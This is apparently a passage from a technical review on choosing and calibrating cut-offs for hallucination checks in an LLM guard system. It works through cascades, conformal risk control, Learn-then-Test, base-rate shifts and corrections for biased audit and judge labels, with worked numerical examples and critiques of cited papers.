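To find the cut-off with the lowest total cost, the operator sorts the labelled answers by score and, for each possible cut-off, adds up what the system would have spent on checks and lost through misses. The five equal bins from the isotonic regression example illustrate this for the choice between the entailment model and the judge at H = 100. The judge costs 0.80 more per answer and prevents 7 more units of loss per ungrounded answer, so in each bin it saves an average of 7 × observed rate − 0.80 per answer.

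| Raw forecast | Observed rate | Judge's saving per answer in this bin | Average saving over all answers if the judge takes this bin and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1% | −0.73 | 0.08 |
| 2% | 4% | −0.52 | 0.23 |
| 15% | 3% | −0.59 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 40% | 2.00 | 0.40 |

The best cut-off is between the raw forecasts of 15% and 30%. Isotonic regression corrected those two forecasts to 3.5% and 15%, which are on either side of the 11.4% threshold, so using that threshold on the corrected forecasts sends the same answers to the judge as using the best cut-off on the raw ones.

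### Why tuning and recalibration agree

The match is no accident. Suppose there is one switching threshold t, and the calibration curve c(p) never falls as the score p rises.

1. Giving an answer with score p the heavier action saves (catch_j − catch_i) × H × (c(p) − t) on average. This is the regret formula without the absolute value.
2. The saving is negative where c(p) is below t and positive where it is above. Because the curve never falls, all the negative savings come at lower scores than the positive ones.
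3. Lowering the cut-off from the top adds positive savings until the curve reaches t, and only losses after that. The cheapest cut-off is therefore the score at which c(p) reaches t.
4. A system with recalibrated forecasts uses the heavier action when c(p) is at least t. Those are the same answers.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove this equivalence for the true calibration curve. Apart from ties, it also holds on a finite set of labels if the map is fitted by isotonic regression. A Platt map can cross the threshold at a different score, because labels far from the threshold also affect its fit. A menu with three thresholds needs three cut-offs, which the operator can find one at a time.

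### When they differ

When H varies by request, a tuned system needs a separate cut-off for each value of H, and new cut-offs when prices change. At H = 1,000, for example, the judge's threshold is 0.0114, so every answer in the table above with a raw forecast of 2% or more should go to the judge. The operator can find these cut-offs without new labels if the old scores and outcomes have been kept.

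Tuning a single cut-off also loses money when the calibration curve falls over part of its range. Suppose three equally common scores, from lowest to highest, have true risks of 20%, 5% and 30%, and the judge is worth its price only for the first and third. A cut-off low enough to send the first to the judge also sends the second, which saves 0.48 per answer. Sending only the third saves 0.43. Histogram binning can pick out the first and third and save 0.63, but isotonic regression can't, because its risk estimates never fall as the score rises.

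Tuning on outcomes is safer than recalibration in one respect. If the operator runs both checks on every labelled answer and counts what each one catches, the chosen cut-off reflects their measured catch rates, even if these differ from the menu's. Recalibration corrects the risk forecast but leaves any wrong catch rate in the formula.

### Where UCCI's saving comes from

The equivalence casts doubt on the main claim in *UCCI*, that calibration cut the cost of a cascade of two language models by 31%. The models extract camera names, lenses and settings from photo-search queries. A model with four billion parameters answers first, and one with 12 billion takes over if the first answer seems uncertain. The uncertainty score is one minus the average gap between the probabilities of the small model's two most likely choices for each text fragment. Isotonic regression turns this score into an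 error probability, reducing ECE from 0.12 to 0.03.

The experiment split 75,000 labelled queries into 22,500 for fitting the map, 15,000 for choosing the threshold and 37,500 for testing. The chosen threshold is the cheapest that keeps the F1 score at 0.91 or above, so it comes from labelled outcomes, not a cost formula. An isotonic map never reverses the order of two queries, so a cut-off on the raw score can escalate any set of queries that a cut-off on the calibrated probability can.

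The last two columns below are calculated from the reported costs, with one run of the small model as the unit.

| Router | Score | Reported cost | Queries escalated | Cost including the small model's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCCI | Top-two gap, calibrated | 2.08 | 53% | 2.61 |
| Conformal baseline | Top-two gap, raw | 2.18 | 58% | 2.76 |
| Tuned confidence cut-off | Confidence, not further specified | 2.24 | 61% | 2.85 |
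| Entropy cut-off | Average token entropy | 2.31 | 65% | 2.96 |
| Large model only | None | 3.02 | 100% | 3.02 |

The conformal baseline uses the same raw score as UCCI, so the two differ only in where they put the cut-off. The baseline escalates about 5% more of the queries, which should raise F1 by 0.002 to 0.006. Rounding F1 to two decimals could hide a difference that small, so the two routers may be at different points on the same curve. The entropy baseline uses a different score, which probably explains UCCI's larger advantage over it. In the paper's results, the top-two gap gave a better trade-off between cost and accuracy than entropy did.

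Testing a cut-off on the raw top-two gap, tuned to the same F1 target, would settle the question. The paper describes an uncalibrated comparison that selects its threshold the same way, but reports only its ECE, not its cost.

The reported saving is also too large. For an escalated query, the cost formula counts only the large model's run, although the small model has to run first to produce the score. Counting both runs reduces the saving from 31% to about 13%.

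The paper's optimality proof assumes that the large model is equally accurate whichever queries it receives. This nearly held, as the large model's F1 was 0.928 on the escalated queries and 0.932 on all queries. The same comparison is useful for any cascade, because if escalated queries were much harder for both models, the riskiest ones might not be those that gain most from escalation.

### A frozen cut-off for Jev

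Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tuned a confidence cut-off for a cascade of two judges. Jev, one of the decision models described earlier, judges every item first, and GPT-6 Astra judges those where Jev's confidence falls below the cut-off. Most of the items ask which of two responses is better, so the errors are mistaken preferences rather than missed hallucinations. Jev judges each pair in both orders, and its confidence is the average probability it gives to the response it prefers.

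The researchers ran both judges on 96 labelled pairs and chose the most permissive cut-off that kept the cascade within two percentage points of GPT-6's accuracy. That cut-off was a confidence of 0.9. They fixed this selection rule before looking at any outcomes from the 1,610 test pairs and did not adjust the cut-off afterwards.

| Test pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee relative to GPT-6 |
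|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| All | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41% |

The cascade saved 59% of the fee and was slightly more accurate than GPT-6. It can beat GPT-6, the stronger judge, because Jev makes different mistakes and tends to be unsure when it is wrong. The escalated pairs included 85% of Jev's errors. On JudgeBench, which covers difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions, the cascade escalated most pairs to GPT-6 and the saving fell to a third.

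The same selection rule failed with a different second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. It produced a cut-off of 0.7, which lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench and gained 0.8 on RewardBench. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench, so the easier pairs largely determined the cut-off.

### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues drew 2,000 random sets of labelled pairs from the two benchmarks, chose a cut-off on each set and scored it on the remaining pairs. The cut-off lost more than the permitted two points in 40–50% of draws, and more labels did not help. The rule picks the cut-off that requires the least checking within the tolerance, so it tends to use up the whole tolerance, leaving no room for sampling error.

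Their remedy is to apply the limit to a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy difference. For each labelled pair, let d be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. A cut-off qualifies if

average d − 1.645 × (standard deviation of d) / √n ≥ −0.02

Suppose the cascade loses two pairs out of 100 and gains none. The average is −0.02, so the cut-off passes the first rule. The standard deviation is about 0.14, so the lower bound is −0.043 and the cut-off fails the second rule. With about 100 labels, the second rule reduced the chance of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. Choosing a separate cut-off for each benchmark reduced that chance to 0.6%.

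When the two judges' results never differ, the standard deviation is zero, so the lower bound is also zero and the cut-off qualifies. But 100 pairs without a loss are still compatible with a true loss rate of about 3%. The rule also tests several cut-offs on the same labels without correcting for the greater chance that one qualifies by luck. Its 5% failure rate therefore applies to these benchmarks and could be higher on other data.

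A two-point tolerance may also be far too loose for a guard system. If the lost points are all ungrounded answers that reach users, and H is 100, the average loss is 2.0 per answer, twice what it takes to run the judge on every answer.

### The live test and where routing weakened

Li and colleagues then ran the full procedure live on two new sets of pairs on which Jev is weak. They fixed the protocol before making any model calls and used 100 labelled pairs from each set to choose a cut-off. The lower-bound rule gave cut-offs of 0.95 for the first set and 0.99 for the second. On the other 570 pairs, Jev alone was right 76.1% of the time, while the cascade and GPT-6 were each right 90.2%. The 95% interval for the difference between the cascade and GPT-6 was 0.7 points either way.

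To match GPT-6's accuracy, the cascade had to escalate 74% of pairs, so it saved only about a quarter of the fee. It saved almost no time, with a median of 1.87 seconds per pair compared with 1.91 for GPT-6. The earlier cut-off of 0.9 would have reduced the fee to 62% of GPT-6's and lowered accuracy by half a point.

Confidence was a poorer guide when the wrong response was written more elaborately than the right one. The AUROC for separating Jev's correct verdicts from its errors was 0.76 on these pairs, compared with 0.84 when both responses were written in the same style. A cut-off of 0.9 would have lost one point of accuracy. Matching GPT-6 would have required a cut-off of 0.99, which escalates 76% of pairs. On pairs testing whether a response followed explicit formatting instructions, the AUROC was 0.57. When Jev had to find hallucinations in general prose without a reference text, it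 was 0.50, no better than chance, so no cut-off could help.

The test closest to checking answers against documents used 3,000 short answers from HaluEval, each with supporting evidence. A cut-off of 0.9 escalated 17% of the answers and kept 99.8% of GPT-6's accuracy at 20% of its fee. The researchers chose this cut-off after seeing the results.

### Conformal risk control

Some operators have a limit on errors, perhaps set by a contract, instead of a value for H. They can loosen the cut-off until the error rate on labelled answers is just within the limit, as Phillips and colleagues did. When that study used entropy scores alone, error rates exceeded strict targets, partly because many answers, right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, so no cut-off could separate them. Combining entropy with a probe trained to predict correctness generally brought error rates closer to the targets.

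Sampling error is a separate problem, and *conformal risk control* deals with it by adding one imaginary error. The method assumes that the new answer is *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, which means that any ordering of them is equally likely. It also assumes that the loss on each answer has a known maximum, and that making the cut-off more permissive never reduces the loss on any answer.

Suppose an operator has 999 labelled answers and wants at most 1% of all answers to be both ungrounded and released. The loss is 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise. The operator loosens the cut-off for as long as

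(ungrounded answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.01

With n = 999, up to nine of the released answers can be ungrounded. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next answer is ungrounded and released.

The guarantee is that the next answer has at most a 1% chance of being both ungrounded and released. This is an average over every labelled sample the operator might have drawn, so the cut-off from one sample could have a true rate of 1.3%. The 1% is also a share of all answers, so if the system releases 30% of them, up to 3.3% of the released answers could be ungrounded.

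### Learn-then-Test

*Learn-then-Test* can limit the error rate among released answers even though that rate may fall when a looser cut-off lets in more safe answers. Conformal risk control can't do this directly, because it requires that the rate never fall as the cut-off loosens. *Learn-then-Test* runs a hypothesis test on each candidate cut-off and accepts only those whose results would be unlikely if their true error rate were above the limit. It needs independent labelled answers from the same distribution as the traffic.

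Suppose the limit is 5% of released answers, and the operator accepts a 10% chance of approving a cut-off that exceeds it. The operator lists three cut-offs before seeing the labels and tests them from strictest to loosest, stopping at the first failure.

| Cut-off | Labelled answers released | Ungrounded | Observed rate | Chance of so few if the true rate were 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 4 | 2% | 2.6% |
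| Medium | 400 | 12 | 3% | 3.6% |
| Loose | 600 | 27 | 4.5% | 33% |

The first two cut-offs pass because a true rate of 5% would produce results as good as theirs less than 10% of the time. For the third, that chance is about a third, so it fails even though its observed rate is within the limit. The operator can use either of the first two.

Each test can use the full 10% because of the stopping rule. The procedure can't approve any bad cut-off unless it first approves the earliest bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most 10%. So in at least 90% of possible labelled samples, every approved cut-off has a true error rate of at most 5%. Unlike the guarantee from conformal risk control, this one applies to the cut-off in use, except in the samples, at most 10%, where the procedure fails.

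### BalanceRAG

*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of testing to a system with two cut-offs. The model first answers from memory, and the system accepts the answer if its uncertainty is below the first cut-off. Otherwise, the system retrieves passages, generates a second answer and accepts it if its uncertainty is below the second cut-off. If neither answer is accepted, the system declines to answer.

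BalanceRAG sets the cut-offs for the two stages together by testing pairs of cut-offs arranged in a grid. Setting them separately would mean dividing the permitted 10% failure chance between the stages. BalanceRAG uses part of the labelled data to pick a promising pair to start from, and gives that pair the whole 10%. When a pair passes, its share of the 10% moves to slightly more permissive neighbours. The system uses the passing pair that accepts the most answers.

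The comparison below uses Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. The first two rows show how many correct answers were accepted when at most 11% of accepted answers may be wrong (15% on Natural Questions).

| Question set | Memory only | Always retrieve | Separate cut-offs | BalanceRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 988 | 1,390 | 1,028 | 1,643 |
| SQuAD | No valid cut-off | 1,546 | No valid cut-off | 1,484 |
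| Natural Questions | No valid cut-off | 489 | No valid cut-off | 447 |

BalanceRAG clearly does best on TriviaQA, where the model often knows the answer. On the other two datasets, always retrieving gives more correct answers because the model's memory alone is rarely reliable enough. In repeated TriviaQA splits with two of the models, fewer than 10% of the splits exceeded the limit at any target level, which is consistent with the guarantee.

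The same tests can also cap how often the system retrieves. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a 20% cap reduced the share of questions answered with retrieval from 36% to 17%, while the number of correct answers fell only from 2,738 to 2,692. However, Jia and colleagues don't count the computation needed to produce the uncertainty scores. Their default score, semantic entropy, requires several sampled answers to each question, so the real saving in computation is smaller and could disappear. Their error limits, between 11% and 19%, are also far above most thresholds on a guard menu.

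### Conformal Cascade

*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses sets of possible answers instead of a confidence cut-off. The small model answers each multiple-choice question 16 times. Each option's score is one minus its share of those answers, so options chosen more often score lower. The system records the correct option's score on each labelled question, then finds a limit that, say, 90% of these scores fall at or below. With 199 labelled questions, the limit is the 180th lowest score.

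For a new question, the system keeps every option with a score at or below the limit. It accepts the answer if one option remains and otherwise passes the question to the larger model. Suppose the small model chooses A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. Their scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. With a limit of 0.5, only A remains and the system accepts it. With a limit of 0.8, both A and B remain, so the larger model answers. A guard system could use the same method with two options, "grounded" and "ungrounded", and escalate whenever both remain.

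At each stage, the set misses the correct option for at most 10% of questions. The system can accept a wrong single option only when a set misses the correct one, so with two stages the chance of accepting a wrong option is at most 20%. To limit that chance to 10%, the operator sets each stage to 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover questions on which the larger model's set also has several options. It also limits errors as a share of all questions, so if the small model accepts only 20% of questions and each stage has a 10% limit, up to half of the answers it accepts could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

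Dou and colleagues tested four model families on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks. The cascade was more accurate than the best simple rule in 49 of the 72 combinations of model family and benchmark, tied in six and did worse in 17. But for both methods they chose the settings that performed best on the test questions, so the results don't show what an operator would get from settings chosen in advance.

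At the 10% setting, the Llama cascade's sets missed the correct option for 13.0% of questions on one medical benchmark and 12.4% on one science benchmark, both within the 20% bound. On MMLU-Pro, the sets never missed it, but the small model's sets typically contained all ten options, so the lack of misses doesn't measure its accuracy. The small model accepted no answers there, and the system ran both models on every question.

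The larger model costs 2.7 times as much as the small one in these tests, so the cascade saves money only if the small model accepts more than 37% of questions. On MMLU, Llama's small model accepted 31%. The cascade therefore cost 2.86 times as much per question as the small model alone, compared with 2.70 times for using the larger model every time. It was 0.3 points more accurate than the larger model.

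### An error limit is not a minimum cost

Even when a limit on average errors holds exactly, the cut-off may be a poor choice. Suppose the limit is 5% and exactly 5% of released answers are ungrounded. If 90% of the released answers have a risk of 1% and the other 10% have a risk of 41%, the low-risk answers keep the average within the limit despite the high-risk ones. At H = 100, releasing an answer with a 41% risk has an expected loss of 41, compared with 2.23 for sending it to the judge. The cut-off with the lowest expected loss depends on the risk of the answers close to it, but a rule that accepts as many answers as the limit allows is based only on the average risk.

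Learn-then-Test's guarantee covers every cut-off that passes, so an operator who has a limit to meet and also knows H can choose the passing cut-off with the lowest cost instead of the most permissive one.

An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. If 90% of released answers concern familiar products and have a 3% error rate, while the rest concern a new product and have a 23% error rate, the total is again 5%. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not protect subgroups. Testing each group separately would protect them, but every group then needs its own labels. Suppose the operator wants 90% confidence overall that ten groups all have error rates below 0.54%, and divides the permitted 10% chance of failure equally among them. The operator then needs at least 851 released answers from each group, all of them grounded.

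All these guarantees also require new answers to resemble the labelled ones, so they can fail when traffic changes.

### Meeting the target by flagging almost everything

A weak detector can guarantee that it catches most hallucinations by flagging nearly every answer. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) set cut-offs to catch 95% of hallucinated answers, using only hallucinated examples. With 599 examples, the cut-off is the 30th lowest score, and a new hallucinated answer has at most a 5% chance of scoring below it. The score averages three measures: how similar the answer's and document's *embeddings* (vectors that represent a text's meaning) are, whether an entailment model finds support for each sentence, and how many of the answer's words have a close match in the document.

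| Test set | Hallucinated answers caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
| WikiBio, biographies by GPT-3 | 97% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |

The detector came close to or exceeded its target on all four sets, but it was useful mainly on the artificial errors. On HaluEval, flagging 95% of answers at random would have done as well. Even with the target lowered to 80%, the detector flagged 90% of the faithful answers.

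Sinha concludes that methods based on similarity of meaning are not enough to detect real hallucinations. The evidence against plain embeddings is strong, but the conclusion is too broad because it includes entailment models. A combination of two entailment models caught 93% of the HaluEval hallucinations and flagged 57% of the faithful answers, which is poor but much better than chance. The RAGTruth result is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 77% to 95%, because it comes from only 65 faithful answers.

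GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge without a tuned cut-off, caught 67% of the HaluEval hallucinations and flagged 7% of the faithful answers. Suppose 5% of answers are hallucinated, and we assign a loss of 100 to each miss and 5 to each good answer blocked. Releasing everything then has an expected loss of 5.00 per answer. The embedding-based detector nearly meets its 95% target, but its expected loss is 5.02 before adding the price of running it. The judge falls far short of that target, yet its expected loss is 1.98, or 2.98 including the menu's price for a judge call.

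## Keeping forecasts reliable in service

Operators fit a recalibration map or tune a cut-off on answers they have labelled, but either can become inaccurate once the system is in use. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the mix of prompts, the model, the search component, the tools and the refusal policy may all change. Operators can correct for a change in the base rate alone by re-estimating that rate, but they need new labels if the kinds of error change. Forecasts can also go wrong when the traffic stays the same, because the labels used to maintain them are incomplete or mistaken.

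### When the base rate changes

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tests a detector in which one language model reads the passages, the question and another model's finished answer. A logistic regression, the probe, converts the reading model's internal state into a probability that the answer is ungrounded. On RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers, 34.9% of which are ungrounded, probes on four reading models had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 and ECEs of 0.073 to 0.088.

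Calibration was worse on parts of the data, reaching an error of 0.121 within one task. The best probe's F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 was 0.763 overall but about 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are ungrounded about 10% of the time. F1 falls with the base rate even if a detector's error rates stay the same, because false alarms make up more of its flags. If the probe's precision and recall were equal on the full test set, the lower base rate alone would reduce F1 to about 0.52. The rest of the fall must have another cause, such as hallucinations that are harder to detect.

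When only the base rate has changed, the odds correction described earlier applies. It follows from Bayes' rule. For answers with a given score,

odds of being ungrounded = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

A risk score's likelihood ratio is how many times more common the score is among ungrounded answers than among grounded ones. If the base rate of ungrounded answers changes but this ratio does not, dividing the forecast odds by the old base-rate odds gives the ratio, and multiplying the ratio by the new base-rate odds gives the corrected odds.

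Suppose forecasts are calibrated at a base rate of 34.9%, and the rate falls to 10%. The base-rate odds fall from 0.536 to 0.111. A forecast of 0.30 has odds of 0.429, so the corrected odds are 0.429 × 0.111 ÷ 0.536 = 0.089, a risk of 0.082. At H = 100, this changes the best action from the judge to the entailment model. An operator who skips the correction loses 0.23 on each answer with this forecast.

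The old base rate in this correction has to match the forecasts, and it may differ from the rate in the training data. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes with balanced class weights, so the raw outputs behave roughly as if half of all answers were ungrounded. With an old base rate of 50%, a forecast of 0.30 would become 0.045. If the forecasts are first recalibrated on a labelled sample, the old base rate is the share of ungrounded answers in that sample.

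Estimating the new base rate requires labeling a random sample of answers. If 20 of 200 answers are ungrounded, the 95% interval for the base rate is about 6.6% to 15%, and the corrected forecast could be from 5.3% to 12.3%. That range includes the judge's threshold. With 100 ungrounded answers out of 1,000, the forecast range narrows to 6.7–9.8%, and the entailment model is the right choice across that whole range.

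The first sign of a new base rate is a gap between the average forecast and the hallucination rate in a random audit. To check whether only the base rate has changed, the operator can fit a Platt line to the new labels. If so, and if the forecasts were calibrated before, the slope should stay near 1 while the intercept moves, in this example to −1.57. A slope well away from 1 means that the likelihood ratios have changed too.

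### When the generator, documents or questions change

A new generator may make different kinds of errors, which the base-rate correction can't account for. Suppose the base rate is 10%, and a detector gives its lowest scores to half of all grounded answers but only 2% of ungrounded ones. The risk at those scores is 0.44%, so at H = 100 the system checks these answers with word overlap. The operator then changes to a generator whose unsupported claims are subtler, and 20% of its ungrounded answers get the lowest scores. The base rate is still 10%, so the correction changes nothing, but the risk at those scores is now 4.3%. The system should now check each of these answers with the entailment model, and the regret from using word overlap instead is 1.30.

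Differences in AUROC are evidence of such changes, because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. The best grounding probe had an AUROC of 0.811 on GPT-4's answers and 0.916 on Llama-2-13B's. The GPT-4 figure is imprecise because only 42 of its answers are ungrounded, but the gap suggests that one set of likelihood ratios doesn't fit both generators.

A probe's ranking of answers by risk can hold up better than its calibration when the generator changes. When Rathmayr and colleagues trained a probe without one generator's answers, its AUROC on those answers changed by no more than about 0.02 on average. They did not measure how much the predicted probabilities changed. The probe was more sensitive to the numerical precision of the reading model. They once accidentally loaded that model at a different precision from the one used in training, and AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

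A change in documents and questions can do more harm. In the RAGScope tests, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on word-based features from five collections of questions and tested it on a sixth. Its average AUROC was 0.466, compared with 0.879 when the training and test answers came from the same collections. On RAGTruth its AUROC was 0.218, so it usually ranked grounded answers as riskier than ungrounded ones. The plain word-overlap score, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.702 on RAGTruth.

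Training only on labels from the new collection restored some of the ability to rank answers by risk. The average AUROC was 0.639 with 25 labels, 0.665 with 50 and 0.685 with 200, compared with 0.644 for plain word overlap. Liu and colleagues recommend leaving a classifier from another source switched off until an audit with local labels shows that it works. Fifty labels may be enough to check whether it ranks riskier answers above safer ones, but they are far too few to calibrate it near a threshold of 0.54%.

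Some methods are designed to work without new labels. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) uses a separately trained probe to recalibrate confidence scores on unlabelled prompts from the new setting. But the paper shows that ranking candidate scores by their agreement with an imperfect probe can put them in the wrong order, so an operator still needs labels to tell whether the new scores are better than the old ones.

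Unlabelled data are more useful for deciding when to stop trusting a forecast. In the river study, Yu and colleagues measured how far each day's weather and water readings were from the training data. If a day was further from the training data than 95% of the training days, the system raised its estimated chance of error to at least 50%, which usually sent the prediction to an expert. At ten new river stations, the distance rule flagged every day. The classifier was wrong on 34–83% of days there, depending on the station, but Chow's rule with raw confidence sent only 8–36% of days to review.

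Reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, assuming that the expert was always right. It is a sensible way to start at a new site but expensive to continue, and Yu and colleagues say that sustained use would need local calibration. The rule also isn't triggered when the inputs look the same but their relation to the outcome has changed, as when a new generator writes in a familiar style but makes subtler mistakes.

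### When labels come only from checked answers

The easiest labels to collect come from the system's own checks, but they leave out the errors that the checks miss. Suppose 0.9% of the answers sent to the word-overlap check are ungrounded, and a person examines every answer it flags. The check catches 55% of ungrounded answers, so the logged failure rate is 0.495%. That is below the 0.54% threshold, so the word-overlap check appears justified, even though at the true rate the entailment model would save 0.125 per answer.

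More traffic doesn't help, because the logged rate stays near 0.495%. The same mistake persists for any true risk between 0.54% and 0.99%. The log contains no failures for answers the system releases unchecked, whatever their risk. Dividing the logged rate by the catch rate recovers the true risk of 0.9%, but only if the catch rate is still 55%, and we can't test that from the log.

A related loop can form when the system labels only uncertain cases. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* describes how a poor early estimate can make the uncertain range too narrow. All later labels then come from that range, so the system can't use them to detect that the cut-offs are wrong. One of the paper's two methods avoids this by sampling from every range and giving each record a minimum chance of selection.

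Selecting cases to label based on their forecasts does less damage than selecting them based on their outcomes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a paper on deciding whether to release software changes without a live trial, explains that if selection depends only on a score the operator can see, a model fitted to the labelled cases can be extended to the others. The operator still can't check whether the extension is right without labels for those other cases. If selection depends on something hidden, the extension fails. A log of confirmed flags has this second, worse problem, because whether an ungrounded answer gets a label depends on whether the check caught it.

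The paper's remedy is to run a live trial on a random fraction of the changes that would otherwise go out without one. A guard system can do the same by having people review random answers from every tier, including answers that a check has passed and answers that it never checked. If audit probabilities differ, each audited answer counts as one divided by its probability of being audited:

estimated rate = sum over audited ungrounded answers of (1 / audit probability) ÷ number of answers in the tier

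Suppose 30,000 answers a month are checked by word overlap and their true risk is 0.9%, so about 270 are ungrounded. The check catches 148 of these and raises no false alarms. Reviewers already examine every flagged answer, so the audit probability for flagged answers is 1. The operator also audits 5% of the unflagged answers and finds about six ungrounded ones, each with a weight of 20. The estimated risk is (148 + 6 × 20) ÷ 30,000, or 0.89%. The 95% interval is about 0.64% to 1.4%, entirely above the threshold.

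At the default price of 5 per review, the roughly 1,500 extra reviews cost 7,500. Moving the tier to the entailment model saves about 3,750 a month, so the audit recovers its cost in two months. If the light check had been adequate, the audit would have saved nothing. Repeating the audit every quarter would add about 0.08 to the cost of each answer in the tier, about eight times the 0.01 cost of the check itself. The number of reviews needed depends on the precision required, not on traffic, so an operator with ten times as many answers would pay about a tenth as much per answer.

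Focusing on the unflagged answers most likely to contain misses can reduce the number of reviews needed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) considers job postings labelled by a language model. If 13% of postings belong to the category of interest and the model misses 55% of those, a random sample of 250 contains only about 18 misses. The paper recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged postings, and reading more of the unflagged ones where misses are likely. A guard system could similarly audit more of the answers that only just passed a check. But an answer with a very small chance of selection gets a very large weight, so one unexpected failure could dominate the estimate.

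### When a judge supplies the labels

Human labels are expensive, so operators often have a judge model label the audit sample. The judge's mistakes then bias the estimated rate, but the operator can correct for them if their frequency is known. Let *sensitivity* be the judge's catch rate and *specificity* be one minus its false-alarm rate. If the true rate is θ, the judge's observed rate is

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

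The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula for judge models and traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed rate of 0.13 implies a true rate of 0.08 ÷ 0.75 = 0.107. At H = 100, the observed rate is above the judge's threshold of 0.114 but the corrected rate is below it, so the entailment model is the right check for these answers. Using the judge instead would have raised the expected loss by only 0.05 per answer, because the true rate is close to the threshold.

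The correction is much less dependable for low-risk answers. This judge marks 5% of grounded answers as ungrounded (a specificity of 0.95), so its observed rate would be 5% even if every answer were grounded. An observed rate of 5.2% implies a true rate of 0.27% at that specificity, but 0.93% if the specificity is 0.955, and those two rates warrant different actions. Estimating a true rate near 0.54% to within 0.2 percentage points would require about 81,000 human-labeled grounded answers to measure the specificity. Having people label the low-risk answers directly takes about 5,200 labels for the same precision, so judge labels are a poor choice near the lower thresholds.

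*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) allows for this uncertainty by resampling the judge's error rates along with the data. Its judge, which decides whether two reviewers have made a similar point, was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its specificity is 0.968 (95% interval about 0.91 to 0.99). At an observed rate of 13%, uncertainty about specificity alone would put the true rate between 5% and 14%.

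*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Low sensitivity is a problem even when false alarms are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a live transaction system that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns that people had identified. The paper concludes that, without independent human labels, a reported failure rate of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate. It also warns that the one-fifth figure counts patterns, while the correction needs the share of individual failures caught. Likewise, a sensitivity measured per claim would be wrong for correcting a rate of ungrounded answers.

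Reusing old values for sensitivity and specificity assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on new traffic. If a new generator's errors are subtler and sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50, a true rate of 10.7% produces an observed rate of 9.8%. Correcting this with the old values gives 6.4%, which the operator would mistake for an improvement.

A safer method draws a few human labels from the current traffic and uses the judge only to make the estimate more precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the formula

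estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in the sample)

where λ determines how much weight the judge gets. Suppose people mark 10% of a random sample as ungrounded, the judge marks 12% of the same sample, and it marks 13% of all traffic. The sample seems to contain slightly fewer risky answers than usual, so with λ = 1 the estimate rises to 11%. A poor judge makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the human labels come from the same traffic.

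### Refitting while the system runs

Online recalibration updates the map as labels arrive. *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (Liskowski, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for Snowflake's database software, where a smaller model assesses each row of a table and sends uncertain rows to a larger model. The larger model's answers serve as labels for the smooth recalibration curve from *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL*.

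The system treats every row as uncertain until it has a minimum number of labels of each kind. It then fits the curve and chooses cut-offs, and refits whenever the number of labels has doubled. The refit runs while the larger model is processing a batch of about 4,000 rows, so it adds almost no delay, but the new cut-offs are always one batch behind. Where the curve is uncertain, random variation in the scores sends some extra rows to the larger model.

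In the earlier paper's tests, this method reached an F1 of 0.95 on one set of questions by sending 29% of rows to the larger model. A cascade that set its cut-offs from a single sample in each batch had to send 70%. On another dataset, the refitted method needed to send 62% of rows, compared with 56% for the cascade. All these F1 scores treat the larger model's verdicts as correct, so they don't measure errors that both models make.

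The refitting schedule suits a single database query better than a service that runs for months. The software discards the curve when the query ends, but a guard system keeps accumulating labels, so each doubling takes longer. Suppose the risk at a certain score rises from 2% to 18% just after a refit on 12,800 labels. The next refit comes after another 12,800 labels and weights the old and new ones equally, so it estimates a risk of about 10%. At H = 100, the system still chooses the entailment model when the judge would be better. A guard system should therefore refit on a recent window of labels or give old labels less weight. It also needs a permanent random audit to detect later changes, because the random variation fades as the curve becomes more certain.

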